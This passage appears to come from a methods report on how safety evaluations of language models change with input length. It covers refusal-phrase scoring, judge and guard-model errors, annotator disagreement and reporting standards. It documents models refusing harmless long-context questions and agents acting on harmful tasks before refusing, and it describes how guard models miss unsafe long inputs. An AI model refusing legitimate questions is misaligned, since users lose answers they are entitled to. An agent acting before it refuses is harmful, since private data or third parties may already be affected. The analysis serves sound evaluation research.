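The harmful response rate over coherent responses can also mislead, because the 60 documents that still get a coherent response may not be typical. If they include all 25 documents that led to harmful responses when short, the rate on those 60 has fallen from 42% to 33%. If they include none of the 25, it has risen from zero to 33%. The totals fit both cases, so researchers have to compare each document's long version with its own short version.

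### Searching for refusal phrases

A simple way to score responses is to search for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every response without one as harmful. In the invented example, this method would give a harmful response rate of 25% on short inputs and 70% on long ones, because it counts confused and garbled text as harmful. According to *INSEP*, earlier studies have repeatedly found that phrase matching overstates how often attacks succeed.

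The method can also err in the opposite direction when the output is long. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) prints a list of phrases, any one of which marks a response as a refusal, and the list includes ordinary wording such as "never" and "is not". If such wording appears by chance once per 1,000 words, about 10% of 100-word responses and 86% of 2,000-word responses will contain it. In a task such as polishing an English text, the output grows with the input, so the measured refusal rate would rise even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

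### Automatic labels

Chu and colleagues used OpenAI's Moderation API for their main experiment. They first checked it on 600 ordinary responses that two people had labelled independently. The annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The Moderation API matched the human labels about 81% of the time. Llama Guard 2 and 3 did about as well, while the first Llama Guard and Google's Perspective API were below 73%.

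The automatic labels were 81% accurate, so roughly 114 of the 600 were wrong. The researchers accepted this for the main experiment but used human labels in the length tests. Changing the length of the harmful text or its share of the input changed the responses in ways that made the automatic labels less reliable.

Labelling errors do the most damage when they depend on length. If p is the true share of harmful responses, S the share of harmful responses that the classifier catches and F the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

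measured rate = Sp + F(1 − p).

If S and F are the same at every length, a true change in p appears S − F times as large, so it shrinks but keeps its direction. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives realistic values for short responses. Its authors labelled 200 responses without seeing which model had written them and called 112 unsafe. Their language-model judge missed 13 of these and wrongly flagged one of the 88 safe responses, so S was 0.88 and F was 0.01. With those values, a true rise of 20 points would be measured as a rise of about 17.

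Suppose that S falls from 0.9 on short responses to 0.7 on long ones, that F is zero, and that half of all responses are harmful at both lengths. The measured rate falls from 45% to 35%, although the true rate is still 50%. This could happen in practice, because Chen and colleagues found that guard models catch less unsafe text as inputs get longer, even when the whole input is one unsafe passage repeated.

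*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges with high validation scores on ordinary responses can become unreliable on the unusual responses that adversarial tests produce, including distorted text. Garbled output from an overfilled context window is also distorted, but the study did not test it.

Automatic judges don't all err in the same direction. The judge in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* mostly missed harm. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges scored 185 responses and mostly made the opposite error. One flagged six responses that people had labelled safe, the other flagged seven, and each missed one unsafe response.

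### Human labels

Human annotators can also disagree. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two annotators and an automatic judge labeled the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. One annotator marked 161 as harmful (15.3%), the other 103 (9.8%) and the judge 163 (15.5%). The 5.5-point gap between the annotators is not much smaller than the largest rise on Llama 2 in the repetition test, 7.8 points.

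Disagreement between annotators matters less if the same people label responses of every length, because a strict annotator will be strict throughout. If one person labelled the short responses and another the long ones, their disagreement would look like an effect of length. Chu and colleagues avoided this by having both annotators label each response.

Annotators' expectations can also affect their labels. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* hid the model, the test condition and the automatic labels from its two annotators, who agreed on 183 of 185 refusal labels. A translation test can't fully hide the condition, because a long response reveals that the input was long.

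Scoring also needs a rule for ambiguous responses. Chu and colleagues labelled them harmless, which made little difference in their ordinary sample because fewer than 1% of responses were ambiguous. Long inputs may produce more unfinished or muddled responses, and the same rule would then lower the measured rate of harmful responses at the lengths under study. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* instead left two uncertain ratings out of its agreement figures and reported that they existed.

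### Guard models that return no valid label

A guard model has to return its verdict in a fixed format so that software can read it. On inputs of 32,768 words, four of the guard models that Chen and colleagues tested often didn't follow the format. The researchers scored every unparseable output as wrong, so it counted as a false alarm on a safe input and a miss on an unsafe one.

How an unparseable output is handled depends on the operator's software. If the software blocks the input whenever it finds no valid label, it will stop some unsafe inputs that the researchers counted as misses. The published percentages fit 1,600 safe and 2,200 unsafe inputs at this length, which is enough to calculate a range for how many of each model's unparseable outputs came from unsafe inputs. WildGuard, for example, produced 1,509 unparseable outputs but got only 689 safe inputs wrong, so at least 820 of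 the unparseable outputs came from unsafe inputs.

| Guard model | Unparseable outputs | Published recall of unsafe inputs | Recall if software blocks unparseable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 39.71% | 0.09% | 37% to 69% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 36.03% | 16.86% | 46% to 79% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 7.45% | 25.09% | 27% to 38% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 6.50% | 68.91% | 69% to 80% |

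WildGuard almost never recognised unsafe text at this length under either rule. Blocking every input that produced an unparseable output would stop many unsafe inputs, but only because the model had failed to give a usable answer, and it would block safe inputs for the same reason. Letting those inputs through would remove the false alarms but leave nearly every unsafe input undetected. A single recall figure does not show the effect of this choice, so operators also need the share of outputs that were unparseable.

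### Refusals of harmless questions

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gives the clearest evidence that refusals can rise with length for reasons unrelated to harm. The study, a July preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gave five models long descriptions of invented star systems, guilds and creatures. Some questions contained a false premise. For example, one asked whether a star was 500 thousand kilometres wide, when the text gave 412 thousand. The model should have corrected the figure. As the text grew longer, the models declined to answer more often.

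| Model | Weights | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 0.0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 27B | Open | 0.8% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 35B | Open | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% |

The lengths in this table are nominal, and the longest texts ran from about 94,000 to 128,000 tokens, depending on their format. Sonnet and Gemini also received texts of up to 512,000 tokens. At that length, Sonnet declined 78.8% of the questions and Gemini declined 25.0%.

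These refusals make a model less useful, not safer, because the questions are harmless and the right answer is in the text. A failure to find the facts doesn't fully explain the refusals. At 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of direct questions about the text correctly, yet Claude Haiku declined 70.4% of the questions with a false premise. Eliav suggests that developers may have trained models to abstain when unsure, but has not tested this.

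Claude Haiku is a closed model, so its figures are weak evidence of how much an open-weight model would change. The two Qwen models changed in the same direction but much less, and the 35B model's rise was uneven. The samples are also small, with each percentage in the table based on 240 responses to only 20 questions, asked three times in each of four formats. The questions differed between lengths, so Eliav also asked a fixed set of 20 at every length, and refusals rose on those too.

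Other questions in the same study asked for facts that the text never gave, and Eliav counted declining to answer as correct. None of the models invented an answer in 5,760 responses, but a model that declined every question would also have had a perfect score. A safety test that contains only harmful inputs has the same flaw, because a model can pass it by refusing everything.

If a model refuses 80% of long harmful documents and 70% of harmless controls of the same length, the harmful content accounts for a difference of only 10 percentage points.

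### Refusals after an agent has begun to act

The timing of a refusal also matters when a model can use tools. Hadeliya and colleagues call a refusal immediate if the model declines straight after reading the task and delayed if it has already called at least one tool. The refusal rate counts both equally, even though the share of delayed refusals grew with padding.

The steps of a task may differ in how harmful they look, and long inputs may make a model slower to recognise what the whole task is for. Outside a simulation, an agent might collect private data or contact someone before refusing.

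The refusal rate can stay the same while an agent acts on more harmful tasks. Suppose an agent refuses 20 of 44 harmful tasks at both a short and a long input length. On short inputs all 20 refusals are immediate, but on long inputs 10 come after a tool call. The refusal rate is 45% at both lengths, but the number of harmful tasks on which the agent has acted rises from 24 to 34. Hadeliya and colleagues propose monitoring an agent's intermediate actions for this reason.

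The researchers used GPT-4.1-nano to label refusals for three of the four models. It missed many of GPT-5's refusals because GPT-5 often proposed a harmless alternative instead of plainly declining, so they labeled GPT-5's responses using GPT-4o with stricter instructions. GPT-5's refusal rates at different input lengths can still be compared with each other, but they are harder to compare with the other models' rates.

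### What researchers need to report

Readers can interpret a length effect only if researchers publish more than one rate. They need:

1. The number of responses with each of the four outcomes at each length, and the rule for responses that fit two.
2. The number of inputs whose outcome changed between lengths, and how it changed.
3. The same counts for harmless inputs of equal length and similar form, with the same task.
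4. The method of labelling, and its agreement with human labels at each length, with missed harm and false alarms given separately.
5. The treatment of unparseable, uncertain and missing outputs, including whether they stay in the denominator.
6. The number of input and output tokens that the model actually processed, and the context limit that the software applied.
7. For agents, the actions that came before each refusal.

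Checking labels at each length takes the most work, and a small check gives only a rough estimate of their accuracy. If an automatic judge agrees with people on 45 of 50 long responses, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The first two items take almost no extra work once the labels exist. Researchers can publish the label of every response without the harmful text, and readers can then calculate the rate over whichever denominator suits their question.
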